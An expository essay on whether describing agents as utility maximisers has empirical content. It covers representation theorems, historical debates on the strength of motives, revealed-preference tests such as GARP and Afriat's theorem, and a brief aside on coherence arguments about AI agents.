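# Whether utility representations of behaviour are empty, and what coherence theorems say about AI agents

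## Preferences, utility functions and representation theorems

Rational choice theory models an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, as picking the available option it ranks highest. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the order of the numbers matches the agent's ranking. The highest-ranked option is then the one with the largest number. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, philosophers use them to study what makes preferences consistent, and some AI safety researchers use them to reason about how capable AI systems will behave.

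An old objection holds that calling someone a utility maximiser conveys no information about them, because some utility function fits whatever they do. If a woman gives her savings away, she maximises a function that assigns high utility to generosity, but if she had kept the money, she would have maximised one that assigns high utility to wealth. The objection is right about some versions of the claim and wrong about others, depending on the exact definitions.

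### Rankings and numbers

A preference relation is a ranking of options. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when both hold.

Suppose an agent ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above a cherry. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only their order matters. Economists call such an assignment of numbers an ordinal utility function. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that, with finitely many options, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair of options and its preferences never form a cycle.

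Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses an example to show how utilities can represent preferences. Jill lists her alternatives on lined paper, putting those she prefers on higher rows and ties on the same row. She can place every alternative because she can compare any two, and none needs more than one row because her preferences do not cycle. She then numbers the rows, giving higher rows higher numbers, and these numbers are her utilities. Jill takes the banana over the cherry because she prefers it. The banana's higher utility represents that preference but does not explain it, and nothing in the example makes utility a substance that she wants more of.

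Ordinal utilities, which represent only the order of someone's preferences, are not enough to compare options that involve chance. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and the natural way to score it is by its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry, and consider a coin toss between the apple and the cherry. If the utilities of the apple, banana and cherry are 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as the banana. If they are 100, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 50.5, far above the banana's. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking of the fruit, so the ranking doesn't determine how the toss compares with the banana. Comparing lotteries by expected utility requires numbers whose gaps carry information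 as well as their order.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified the preferences for which such numbers exist. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising a utility function or its expectation. The notation pA + (1−p)B means the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C may be sure outcomes or lotteries, and the agent has to rank every possible lottery over the outcomes. The theorem has four axioms.

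- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p from 0 to 1 at which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

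Continuity seems false to many people when the worst outcome is death, because they believe they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10. Steele and Stefánsson reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so would accept a very small risk of death for $10.

The theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, runs in both directions. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, then there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

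A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ) for a lottery L that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Conversely, if such a function exists, the preferences satisfy all four axioms. The converse gets less attention, but it matters a good deal for the charge of emptiness: any breach of an axiom shows that the agent does not maximise the expectation of any utility function on those outcomes.

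The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any constant b and any a greater than 0, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Utilities likewise allow us to compare the gaps between outcomes for a single agent, but not to say that one outcome is twice as good as another or that one person wants something more than someone else does.

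The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, assuming that the agent is not indifferent between them. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any other outcome and some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble without changing how the agent ranks the lottery. The result is a compound lottery whose only final prizes are the best and worst outcomes. The theorem assumes that the agent treats this compound lottery the same as a simple lottery with the same overall chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so it ranks lotteries by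 expected utility.

### A prediction about fruit

Suppose the agent that ranks apple over banana over cherry is indifferent between a banana and a lottery with a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of a cherry. If we set the apple's utility at 1 and the cherry's at 0, the lottery's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the banana's utility must also be 0.6.

Next, the agent is offered a choice between a banana and a gamble that gives it an apple or a cherry with equal probability. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 and the banana's is 0.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the banana.

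The agent might prefer the 50% gamble to the banana. It regards the banana as just as good as the 60% gamble, so by transitivity it must prefer the 50% gamble to the 60% gamble. But the gambles differ only in a 10% chance that yields an apple in the 60% gamble and a cherry in the 50% gamble. Since the agent prefers apples to cherries, independence requires it to prefer the 60% gamble. No assignment of utilities to the three fruits can reproduce all of these preferences, so the theory rules out this behaviour.

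This prediction required the stated indifference as well as the theorem. Without that indifference, the banana's utility could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer who saw the agent take the gamble could set the utility at 0.3, and one who saw the agent take the banana could set it at 0.6. Either choice by itself fits some utility function, and expected utility theory rules out only certain combinations of choices.

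Given this indifference, the theory rules out many other preferences. Each lottery over the three fruits can be drawn as a point in a triangle with a fruit at each corner. In *Rationality*, the economists Blume and Easley (2007) describe the content of expected utility theory geometrically, as the requirement that sets of equally good lotteries form parallel straight lines. The 60% figure fixes the slope of those lines across the whole triangle, so this one judgement settles every other comparison among these lotteries. For example, a 50% chance of a banana, otherwise a cherry, has expected utility 0.3, so the agent must be indifferent between it and a 30% chance of an apple, otherwise a cherry.

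Experimenters have looked for such failures in people. In the common-ratio effect, subjects who prefer a sure sum to a risky larger one switch to the larger one when the experimenter cuts both chances of winning by the same factor. Researchers now dispute whether the effect is real. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the usual tests, which ask subjects to choose within pairs, are biased when choices are partly random. They asked subjects for valuations instead and found no systematic evidence of the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, answer that valuation tests have their own bias, and defend a stricter version of the paired-choice test. Both sides can test expected utility theory only because it rules out some patterns of choice.

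The fruit prediction assumes that the agent's tastes do not change between the first comparison and the second, and that an apple won in one lottery counts as the same outcome as an apple won in another. A theorist who may relax either assumption whenever a prediction fails can fit almost any behaviour.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given, but most real choices don't come with stated probabilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The agent has to rank all such acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that yields "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold.

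In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own actions, which have probabilities like any others. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem in the 1960s. The agent does not have to rank impossible acts, but its preferences do not pin down a single probability function.

### Describing, explaining, prescribing

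Calling an agent a utility maximiser may describe its behaviour, explain it or judge it against a standard, and each of these claims rules out different things.

As a description, the claim is that the agent's choices fit a certain pattern. Economists in the tradition of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s, define preference by choice, so preferring the banana means being disposed to take it. Blume and Easley point out that the preference relation is then another way of writing down the choices, and that consistency across the menus already observed implies nothing about a new one. The banana prediction went beyond the observed choices because it assumed that the axioms would also hold for a choice the agent had not yet made.

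The descriptive reading also makes the completeness axiom trivial. An agent that must choose always chooses something, so if choice defines preference, no behaviour can violate the axiom. Completeness can fail if preferences are instead judgements about which option is better. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt that an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

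As an explanation, the claim is that the agent's preferences and beliefs together cause its choices. Hausman argues that economists need this stronger notion of preference whatever their official definitions, and gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet because he believes that she is dead. If choice defined preference, he would prefer death to eloping. An explanation of this kind has to fit the evidence about what Romeo believes, while a mere summary of his choices does not. Such explanations can still become trivial. Hausman notes that if economists had no account of what shapes preferences, they would explain every action by saying that the agent preferred it, and they could not predict how investors' preferences for a company's stock would shift after the company settled a lawsuit.

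The prescriptive claim is that the agent ought to satisfy the axioms. Someone who prefers the 50% gamble in the fruit example does not refute this claim, because the prescriptive theorist replies that the person has made a mistake. Here "forbids" means "counts as irrational", and a standard that nobody could fail to meet would be as empty as a description that nothing could contradict. The theorem does not show that rationality requires satisfying the axioms. Showing this takes a separate argument, such as the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

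Blume and Easley complain that many economics textbooks use a money pump to argue that people should have transitive preferences, and then treat transitivity as a fact about consumers. Showing that cyclic preferences would be foolish is not evidence that people don't have them. Blume and Easley are more comfortable with the claim that traders with inconsistent beliefs do badly in financial markets, because such markets exist and the claim can be tested against market data.

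The same distinction applies to AI. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as a "coherence theorem", one of a family that researchers cite when they argue that capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms. He asks why anyone should expect agents to behave as expected utility maximisers, and answers in part that competition may weed out agents whose inconsistencies others can exploit. This is a factual conjecture about which agents survive, and the theorem alone does not support it.

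A claim is emptier when fewer behaviours would contradict it. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Blume and Easley quote, write that "the testable implications of a theory are its content". By that standard, how much content the statement "this agent maximises utility" has depends on what else is specified. It is consistent with any single choice of fruit, but it rules out a great deal of behaviour once the outcomes, the tastes and one indifference are fixed. So each time the statement is made, whether about a shopper or a trained AI system, we should ask what the agent would have to do for it to be false.

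## The claim that whatever opposes a motive is another motive

A smoker who badly wants a cigarette turns one down. An observer who believes that people always follow their strongest motive can say that another motive, perhaps a wish to stay healthy, outweighed the craving. If the smoker cares nothing for health, the observer can suggest pride, fear of a spouse's anger, or a desire to keep a resolution. The observer can count whatever held the smoker back as another motive, so the refusal doesn't refute the rule. Saving a claim about maximisation in this way is called redescription. It can also be done by dividing outcomes more finely, but adding a motive is the older method. Philosophers were arguing about it in a dispute over free will long before economists had utility functions.

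### Weights in a balance

In his fifth paper in the *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke* (1715–16), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz compares motives to weights in a balance. He says that a mind does what its strongest inclination favours, just as the heavier pan sinks. Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and defender of Isaac Newton, had objected that a balance is passive while a mind acts, and that a mind sometimes prefers a weak motive to a strong one.

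Leibniz answers that Clarke treats motives as if they lay outside the mind, like weights in a pan, and the mind had some further disposition to accept or reject them. Leibniz counts any such disposition as a motive, because by motives he means all the dispositions a mind can have to act voluntarily, including both reasons and inclinations that come from passions. A mind that preferred the weaker inclination would therefore be acting differently from how it is disposed to act, which he regards as absurd.

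This argument depends on how broadly Leibniz defines "motive". Once the word covers everything that could sway a choice, only another motive can oppose a motive. Clarke might have described the smoker's resolve as a power to resist the craving, but under Leibniz's definition it counts as an opposing motive.

Leibniz's position does exclude a mind choosing between two options that it sees as exactly equal, because he holds that nothing happens without a sufficient reason for its happening in just that way. Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, argues that such a choice is possible. He says a motive is something the mind has in view. The mind receives an impression from it passively, then acts by a separate power of self-motion. A balance with equal weights stays still, and if it could perceive, it would only perceive that it was stuck. An agent with two equally reasonable ways of acting may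 have strong reasons to act and no reason to prefer either way, but can still take one.

People do seem to manage this. Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who later took Clarke's side, gives the example of a man who owes a shilling and has two hundred equally good ones. He pays without difficulty. A follower of Leibniz can reply that some unnoticed motive drew him to that particular coin, but Reid calls this an arbitrary supposition with no evidence for it. So even where Leibniz's claim excluded something, an extra motive can rescue it. (Modern utility theory has no need of the rescue, since it allows an indifferent agent to take either option.)

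Clarke's power of acting is no easier to test. If the smoker refuses, he has used the power to refuse, and if he gives in, he had the power but did not use it. Clarke's account of what choosing is differs from Leibniz's, but both accounts fit any choice the smoker could make.

### Reid's dilemma

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid believed that agents cause their own actions by exerting a power they could have held back. His main argument about the strength of motives doesn't depend on that belief. In *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, the fourth of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he asks how we can know which of two motives is stronger. Motives of the same kind can be easy to compare, since a £1,000 bribe tempts people more than a £100 one. But people also choose between money and fame, or between duty and ambition. Reid says we must measure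 the strength of such motives either by which one prevails or by some other standard.

Suppose we judge a motive's strength by whether it prevails. The smoker refused the cigarette, so we say his craving was weaker than his concern for his health, and we would have said the reverse if he had smoked it. "The strongest motive prevails" then means only that the motive that prevails is the one that prevails. Reid calls this an identical proposition, and nothing follows from it about whether he will smoke this cigarette or the next.

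Reid proposes two other standards for the strength of a motive. The "animal test" measures an appetite or passion by the effort we feel in resisting it. By this test the smoker's craving is the stronger motive, because refusing takes effort and lighting up would take none. But he refuses, so he has acted against the stronger motive. The "rational test" ranks motives by how well following them fits our duty and serves our real happiness. If this test favours refusing, the law holds when the smoker refuses but fails when he gives in.

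| How we measure strength | The smoker refuses | The smoker gives in |
|---|---|---|
| By which motive wins | Law holds | Law holds |
| By the effort of resisting | Law fails | Law holds |
| By reason's verdict | Law holds | Law fails |

A theorist who measures the smoker's motives by felt effort on the days he smokes and by reason's verdict on the days he refuses will always be right, but has to see what the smoker does before choosing the scale.

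Reid's own tests have problems. A person feels the effort of resisting only while resisting, so it is a poor guide to the strength of a craving that the smoker indulges at once. Reid also believes that the strongest impulse always wins in the lower animals, but a dog cannot report how much effort it is making, and he gives no other way to tell which of its impulses was stronger. A defender of the law can also deny that felt effort measures strength, since a settled concern for health might move someone powerfully without feeling like a push. These objections damage the two tests more than the dilemma, because anyone who rejects both tests still needs another way to measure a motive's strength.

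Reid considers the reply that the "strength" of a motive is what causes it to prevail, and that we infer this cause from its effect, as we infer that the heavier weight is in the pan that sinks. He answers that this assumes motives are the only causes of action, which is what his opponents had to prove. Likewise, when a court finds for one side, we cannot conclude that its lawyer argued more powerfully, because the judge makes the decision.

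### Today's motive and tomorrow's

The philosopher Henry Mansel revived Reid's complaint that the law means only that the prevailing motive prevails, and in the 1860s John Stuart Mill gave a better answer to it. *Mr. J. S. Mill on Free-Will and Necessity*, a hostile review in the Spectator from 1865, quotes his two-part answer.

In the first, Mill offers an independent measure. A motive's strength is proportional to how pleasant the agent expects the desired thing to be, or how painful the thing to be avoided. Where a desire has become a habit, its strength is how complete and prompt the association is between an idea and an act. The reviewer objects that we sense the strength of an impulse more directly than the pleasure we would get from indulging it, so Mill is explaining something obscure by something more obscure. The objection has some force for the smoker, who may crave a cigarette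 intensely while expecting hardly any pleasure from it.

Mill's second answer needs no independent measure of a motive's strength. He argues that "the heavier weight" means only the one that lifts the other, yet saying that the heavier weight lifts the lighter is still informative, because it tells us that there usually is a heavier one and that it is always the same one. Likewise, even if the strongest motive is just the one that prevails, the law has content if the motive that prevails today will prevail tomorrow when everything else is the same. We can then test a motive posited to explain one choice against the next choice.

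The reviewer replies that we can also test metal's weight by lifting it, and that metal keeps its weight from day to day while motives change. If the smoker refuses on Monday and gives in on Tuesday, Mill will say that the smoker's concern for his health must have weakened overnight. Mill could say this, but if he always does, his second answer has no content. He can avoid this by stating, before Tuesday, what would count as the same circumstances, and the answer has only as much content as that statement gives it. The reviewer is in no better position, because his own explanation, that either the motive weakened or the will exerted itself less, also fits whatever the smoker does.

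### Macaulay on self-interest

An empty principle does more damage when someone uses it as a premise. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, tried to deduce from human nature that kings and aristocracies must govern badly. He argued that a man will take what he wants from others if he can. Since a king can, and his desires have no limit, Mill concluded that an unchecked king will leave his subjects with bare subsistence and rule them by terror.

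In his attack on Mill (*Edinburgh Review*, March 1829, reprinted in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*), Macaulay agrees that people always act from self-interest, if this means only that they do as they choose when they can. In this sense, self-interest moves a man who goes without dinner to add a shilling to his hundred thousand pounds, a man who runs into debt to give balls, and a man who risks his life to save an enemy. We can infer from what a man does what he took his interest to be, but we cannot predict what he will do from what we take his interest to be. If we narrow "self-interest" to exclude even one of the motives that can move a human being, the claim is no longer a tautology, but it is false.

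Macaulay accuses Mill of using both senses in turn. It is true by definition that rulers will take what they desire if they can. Mill then reasons as if rulers could satisfy their desires only through plunder and oppression, which is false. Rulers also want people to think well of them, and Macaulay quotes Mill's own essay on jurisprudence, where Mill says that hardly any pain compares with the worst that other people's disapproval can cause. Macaulay also asks whether even one of the hundreds of absolute princes who had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries had governed as Mill's deduction required.

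But Macaulay concludes too quickly that a rule is useless if it is false as a universal law. A defender of Mill in the *Westminster Review*, whom Macaulay took to be Jeremy Bentham, conceded that there were partial exceptions to the rule that men use power as badly as they dare, but argued that nobody should design a government around the exceptions. That position is sensible and has content, but it depends on how common the exceptions are. That is a question for historians, and Mill had claimed to settle the matter without them.

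### From self-interest to utility

Economists later used utility where Mill had used self-interest, and they met the same difficulty. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson traces it in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012). He quotes Paul Samuelson, the founder of revealed preference theory, who recognised in 1937 that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result from such an assumption", meaning that people maximise utility. Hodgson also cites Amartya Sen's point that it is circular to explain behaviour by preferences if preferences are defined only by behaviour. If we say that the smoker refused because he preferred to refuse, our only evidence for that preference is his refusal.

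Hodgson separates two claims that economists often run together. The first is that people maximise payoffs, meaning explicit rewards, usually money, whose expected worth both the players and the experimenter know. Experiments can test this claim. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the division, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about the payoff would accept the smallest positive offer, and a first player who expected this would offer no more. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in a range of cultures and found that players rarely behaved this way and that play varied between cultures. Hodgson regards the strict claim as refuted, though some economists still maintain that people come close to maximising payoffs when the stakes are high enough and they have time to learn the game.

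These experiments don't refute the second claim, that people maximise utility, because a player who turns down money may have got more utility from defending fairness or honour. Herbert Gintis, one of Henrich's co-authors, concludes that such players can be consistent utility maximisers who care about more than their own winnings. Hodgson replies that no experiment could have shown otherwise, because nobody can observe utility. He thinks the claim could be false, since people might in fact be maximising nothing, so he doesn't call it a tautology. But in his view no evidence could ever show that it was false.

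This is right about a theorist who may add a new source of utility after every surprise, but too strong for one who keeps to the sources already named, as one of Hodgson's own examples shows. Subjects sometimes prefer a certain $10 to a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. Hodgson points out that we can reconcile this with utility maximisation by supposing that they dislike risky, low-probability choices.

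But suppose we set the utility of a prize at the square root of its value in dollars, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The certain $10 has a utility of about 3.16, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.02 × 31.6, or about 0.63, so the subject takes the $10. The function also implies that the subject will switch to the gamble once the chance of winning rises above 10%, because 0.1 × 31.6 = 3.16. If the subject still takes the $10 when the chance is 15%, that choice refutes the square-root function. We could replace it with one that implies more caution. But if the same subject then takes the gamble at 12%, no utilities for $0, $10 and $1,000 will fit both choices, provided that the subject prefers more money to less and neither the subject's tastes nor the outcomes have changed.

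The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that a principle of utility maximisation meant to explain all human action is either vacuous, because every instance of behaviour confirms it, or inconsistent. It becomes inconsistent if we give it content by treating maximisation as an aim that people actually have and that overrides all their others. To rank this aim above the rest, an agent would have to compare what they would lose by pursuing it with what they would lose by pursuing something else. In the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper argues that this comparison presupposes that the agent could give the aim up, while the universal principle implies that no agent ever could. So the agent both can and cannot rank the aim against others.

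The charge of inconsistency affects only theorists who think that people aim at utility. Hausman's Jill, whose utilities just number the rows of her list, has no such aim. Piper allows that an outside observer might use maximisation as a criterion for judging actions. An economist who adopts this view avoids the inconsistency but still has to say what behaviour would fail the criterion. Piper's own remedy is to limit the principle's scope. Her arguments still allow the principle to apply to matters such as investments, lottery tickets and insurance, where it is fairly clear beforehand what counts as a gain.

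### The principle as a framework

Defenders can concede that the principle is untestable but deny that this is a fault. Hodgson himself accepts that science needs some untestable assumptions, such as that every event has a cause. A doctor who cannot find the cause of a fever keeps looking rather than concluding that it has none. Similarly, when a player turns down money, an economist can treat the principle as an instruction to find out what else the player wanted. The possible answers lead to different predictions. If players reject low offers because they resent a stingy proposer, they should be more willing to accept the same division when it is decided by dice. If they are protecting their reputations, they should accept low offers more often when nobody will find out. Experiments can decide between these hypotheses, even though they cannot test the principle that suggested them.

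Leibniz would have been comfortable with this defence. He based the claim that people follow their strongest inclination on the principle of sufficient reason rather than on observation. He believed that the best part of philosophy would collapse without that principle.

The defence is good, but it limits what anyone can claim for the principle. If the dice experiment comes out as predicted, the result supports only the hypothesis about resentment, which someone who had never heard of utility could have proposed. Hodgson makes this complaint about Gary Becker, who applied utility theory to many kinds of human behaviour and counted its testable predictions in its favour. Hodgson says that all of those predictions relied on assumptions Becker had added to the theory.

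Hodgson also thinks this framework is bad. Economists have applied it to organisms from bacteria to bears, and he doubts that anything so general can reveal much about human psychology. Saying that an animal crossed a road to maximize its utility is a poor explanation of why it crossed. But generality alone doesn't make a framework bad, since the assumption that every event has a cause is more general still. It is better to judge the framework by whether economists who use it think of good hypotheses they would otherwise have missed. Even if they do, they cannot deduce from the framework alone how anyone will behave, as James Mill mistakenly tried to do with kings.

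### What an independent measure would have to supply

Macaulay doubted that anyone could say in general whether a given man loves fame more than money. He observed that almost anyone short of money would put up with a few sneers for a large sum, while almost nobody who was well off would accept public contempt for a small one. The answer depends on how much reputation and money are at stake and on the man's situation at the time, so a measure of motives has to take these into account.

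Suppose an experimenter pays the smoker to abstain. On Monday, four hours after his last cigarette, he smokes when offered $4 and abstains when offered $6. We can then put the money and the craving on one scale, where his craving minus his concern for his health is worth about $5. We can also predict that on Tuesday, four hours after his last cigarette, he will abstain for $8 and smoke if offered only $2.

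If he smokes on Tuesday despite an offer of $8, the theorist may say that his craving was stronger that day. This is a legitimate explanation if there is evidence other than the cigarette he smoked. For example, he might have gone ten hours without smoking, or rated his urge as much worse before he heard the offer. The theorist would also need to have said on Monday that either of these would raise the amount it takes to stop him from smoking. Without such evidence, saying that his craving was stronger adds nothing to the fact that he smoked.

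Monday's prices also come from choices, so this measure is independent only of the choice it is meant to predict. That is enough to forecast what the smoker will do on Tuesday, but it doesn't show that a craving worth $5 causes his behaviour. To show that, the theorist would need evidence other than the smoker's choices, such as how strong he said the urge was before anyone offered him money.

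## What choices can rule out when the options are fixed

The experimenter who paid the smoker to abstain could predict Tuesday's choice from Monday's because the options were the same on both days. Economists use the same approach to test utility maximisation more generally. They decide beforehand what counts as the same option, assume that tastes do not change, and check whether a single ranking could have produced all of the agent's choices, which is not always the case.

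### Choosing from menus

For each non-empty menu S that an agent might face, a choice function c gives the set c(S) of one or more options in S that the agent is willing to take. The agent maximises a ranking if c(S) always consists of exactly the highest-ranked options in S.

*Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin 2000) discusses two properties of choices, alpha and beta. When we know what an agent would take from every menu, its choices maximise a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they satisfy both properties. Alpha says that if the agent would take x from a menu, it would still take x after other options are removed. In the economist Amartya Sen's example, a world champion who comes from Pakistan must also be a champion of Pakistan. Beta says that if the agent would be willing to take either x or y from a menu, and would still take x after options are added, then it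 would still take y too. In Sen's example, if one champion of Pakistan is a world champion, then all the champions of Pakistan are. If the agent always takes just one option, alpha is enough.

People can fail these conditions. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, recall a diner, invented by Luce and Raiffa, who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. This violates alpha, so no ranking of the three dishes fits. (A theorist could treat steak from a kitchen that serves frog's legs as a different dish, but then the options are no longer fixed.)

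Mongin gives an example that violates only beta. Someone considering three jobs regards each pair as tied, then settles on one when choosing among all three. Mongin sees nothing irrational in this, since the earlier comparisons were only preliminary attempts at a decision. Beta therefore rules out choices that a sensible person might make, so it has content as a description of behaviour but is doubtful as a standard of rationality.

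### Prices and purchases

Economists usually have only a record of prices and what a shopper bought at them, not the shopper's choices from every possible menu. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that utility maximisation alone places no restriction on such a record. A function that gives every basket of goods the same utility fits any purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets may buy any of them. Economists usually rule out such a function by assuming that the shopper always prefers more of a good to less.

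Suppose a shop sells apples for $2 a kilo and bananas for $1 a kilo on the first day, and a buyer takes 2 kilos of apples and 1 of bananas, for $5. A basket with 1 kilo of apples and 2 of bananas would have cost $4. On the second day apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and the buyer takes 1 kilo of apples and 2 of bananas, again for $5. The first day's basket would have cost $4.

No utility function that always values more fruit fits both purchases. On the first day, the buyer could have spent the $5 on 1.25 kilos of apples and 2.5 kilos of bananas, which is more of both fruits than the second day's basket contains. The buyer chose the first day's basket instead, so it must have a higher utility than the second day's. The same reasoning applied to the second day implies the opposite. The buyer was therefore not maximising any such function, unless their tastes changed overnight or the fruit was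 different.

The purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced. A basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the buyer took it when the other cost no more. The weak axiom says that if one basket is directly revealed preferred to a different one, the reverse is never also true. But a buyer can obey this and still reveal a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalised axiom (GARP) covers longer chains like this. If a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from basket x to basket y, the buyer must never take y when x is strictly cheaper. GARP permits ties, because a buyer who is indifferent between two baskets that cost the same may take one today and the other tomorrow.

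Any maximiser who always values more satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse. His theorem says that for any finite record of prices and purchases, the following are equivalent:

- Some utility function that always values more of a good gives each basket the buyer took at least as much utility as any other basket that cost no more at the time.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

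We can read uₜ as the utility of the basket and λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. For the fruit buyer, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Suppose another buyer has $4 each day and takes the basket with more of the cheaper fruit, so 1 kilo of apples and 2 of bananas on the first day and the reverse on the second. Each time the other basket costs $5, which the buyer can't afford. The inequalities hold when both values of u are 0 and both values of λ are 1, and the theorem's proof shows how to turn these numbers into a utility function. Up to a constant, it is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, where a and b are the kilos of apples and bananas. No basket that cost $4 or less on either day has a utility above 4, and both baskets the buyer took have a utility of exactly 4.

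The function that the proof constructs is also continuous and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two baskets has at least the corresponding average of their utilities. So any record that fits a function that always assigns more utility to larger baskets also fits a concave one, and assuming concavity does not make the theory any easier to refute with a record of this kind.

Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that GARP can also narrow a forecast. Suppose we have only seen the first buyer's first purchase and know that this buyer will spend $5 at the second day's prices. The buyer could get anywhere from 0 to 5 kilos of apples and spend the rest on bananas. To satisfy GARP, the buyer must choose more than 1⅔ kilos of apples, because any basket with fewer was affordable on the first day. The first purchase therefore rules out a third of the possible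 second purchases.

### Counting the excluded patterns

We can count how many patterns of choice fit no ranking. Suppose an agent chooses once between each pair of options and is never indifferent. With three options there are three pairs, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of choice. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, and each of the other six matches a ranking. In general, n options have n(n−1)/2 pairs and so 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns, of which n × (n−1) × … × 1 match a ranking.

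| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share that is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | 1 in 9.7 million |

An agent that chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin would probably look like a maximiser if there were three options, but almost certainly not if there were ten. This assumes that we observe its choice from every pair. If we observe only nine choices among ten options, each between neighbours in a list, some ranking will always fit them because they cannot form a cycle.

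### Tests that a random buyer would pass

A shopper's record can also lack the choices that would reveal a cycle. If a household grows richer every year while relative prices barely change, each year's budget may cover everything it could have bought the year before. In that case the budget lines never cross, and any purchases that use the whole budget will satisfy GARP. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, make this point about experiments, where the researcher sets the budgets and can make them cross.

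Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring how demanding a test is by running it on imaginary buyers who choose at random. Each faces the real buyer's prices and budgets and is equally likely to choose any point on each budget line. With $5 to spend on each of the two days at the fruit shop, the budget lines cross at 1⅔ kilos of each fruit. A random buyer fails only by choosing from the apple-heavy third of the first line and the banana-heavy third of the second, which happens one time in nine. Passing this test would therefore have been poor evidence of maximisation, even though failing it was decisive.

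More budgets make a harder test. Andreoni and colleagues apply Bronars's method to two experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner at varying rates of exchange. Random choices violated GARP 75% of the time, while only 9% of the subjects did. In the other, subjects traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Random choices violated GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of the subjects did. Both groups were far more consistent than chance, but nearly half of the second group made choices that the theory rules out.

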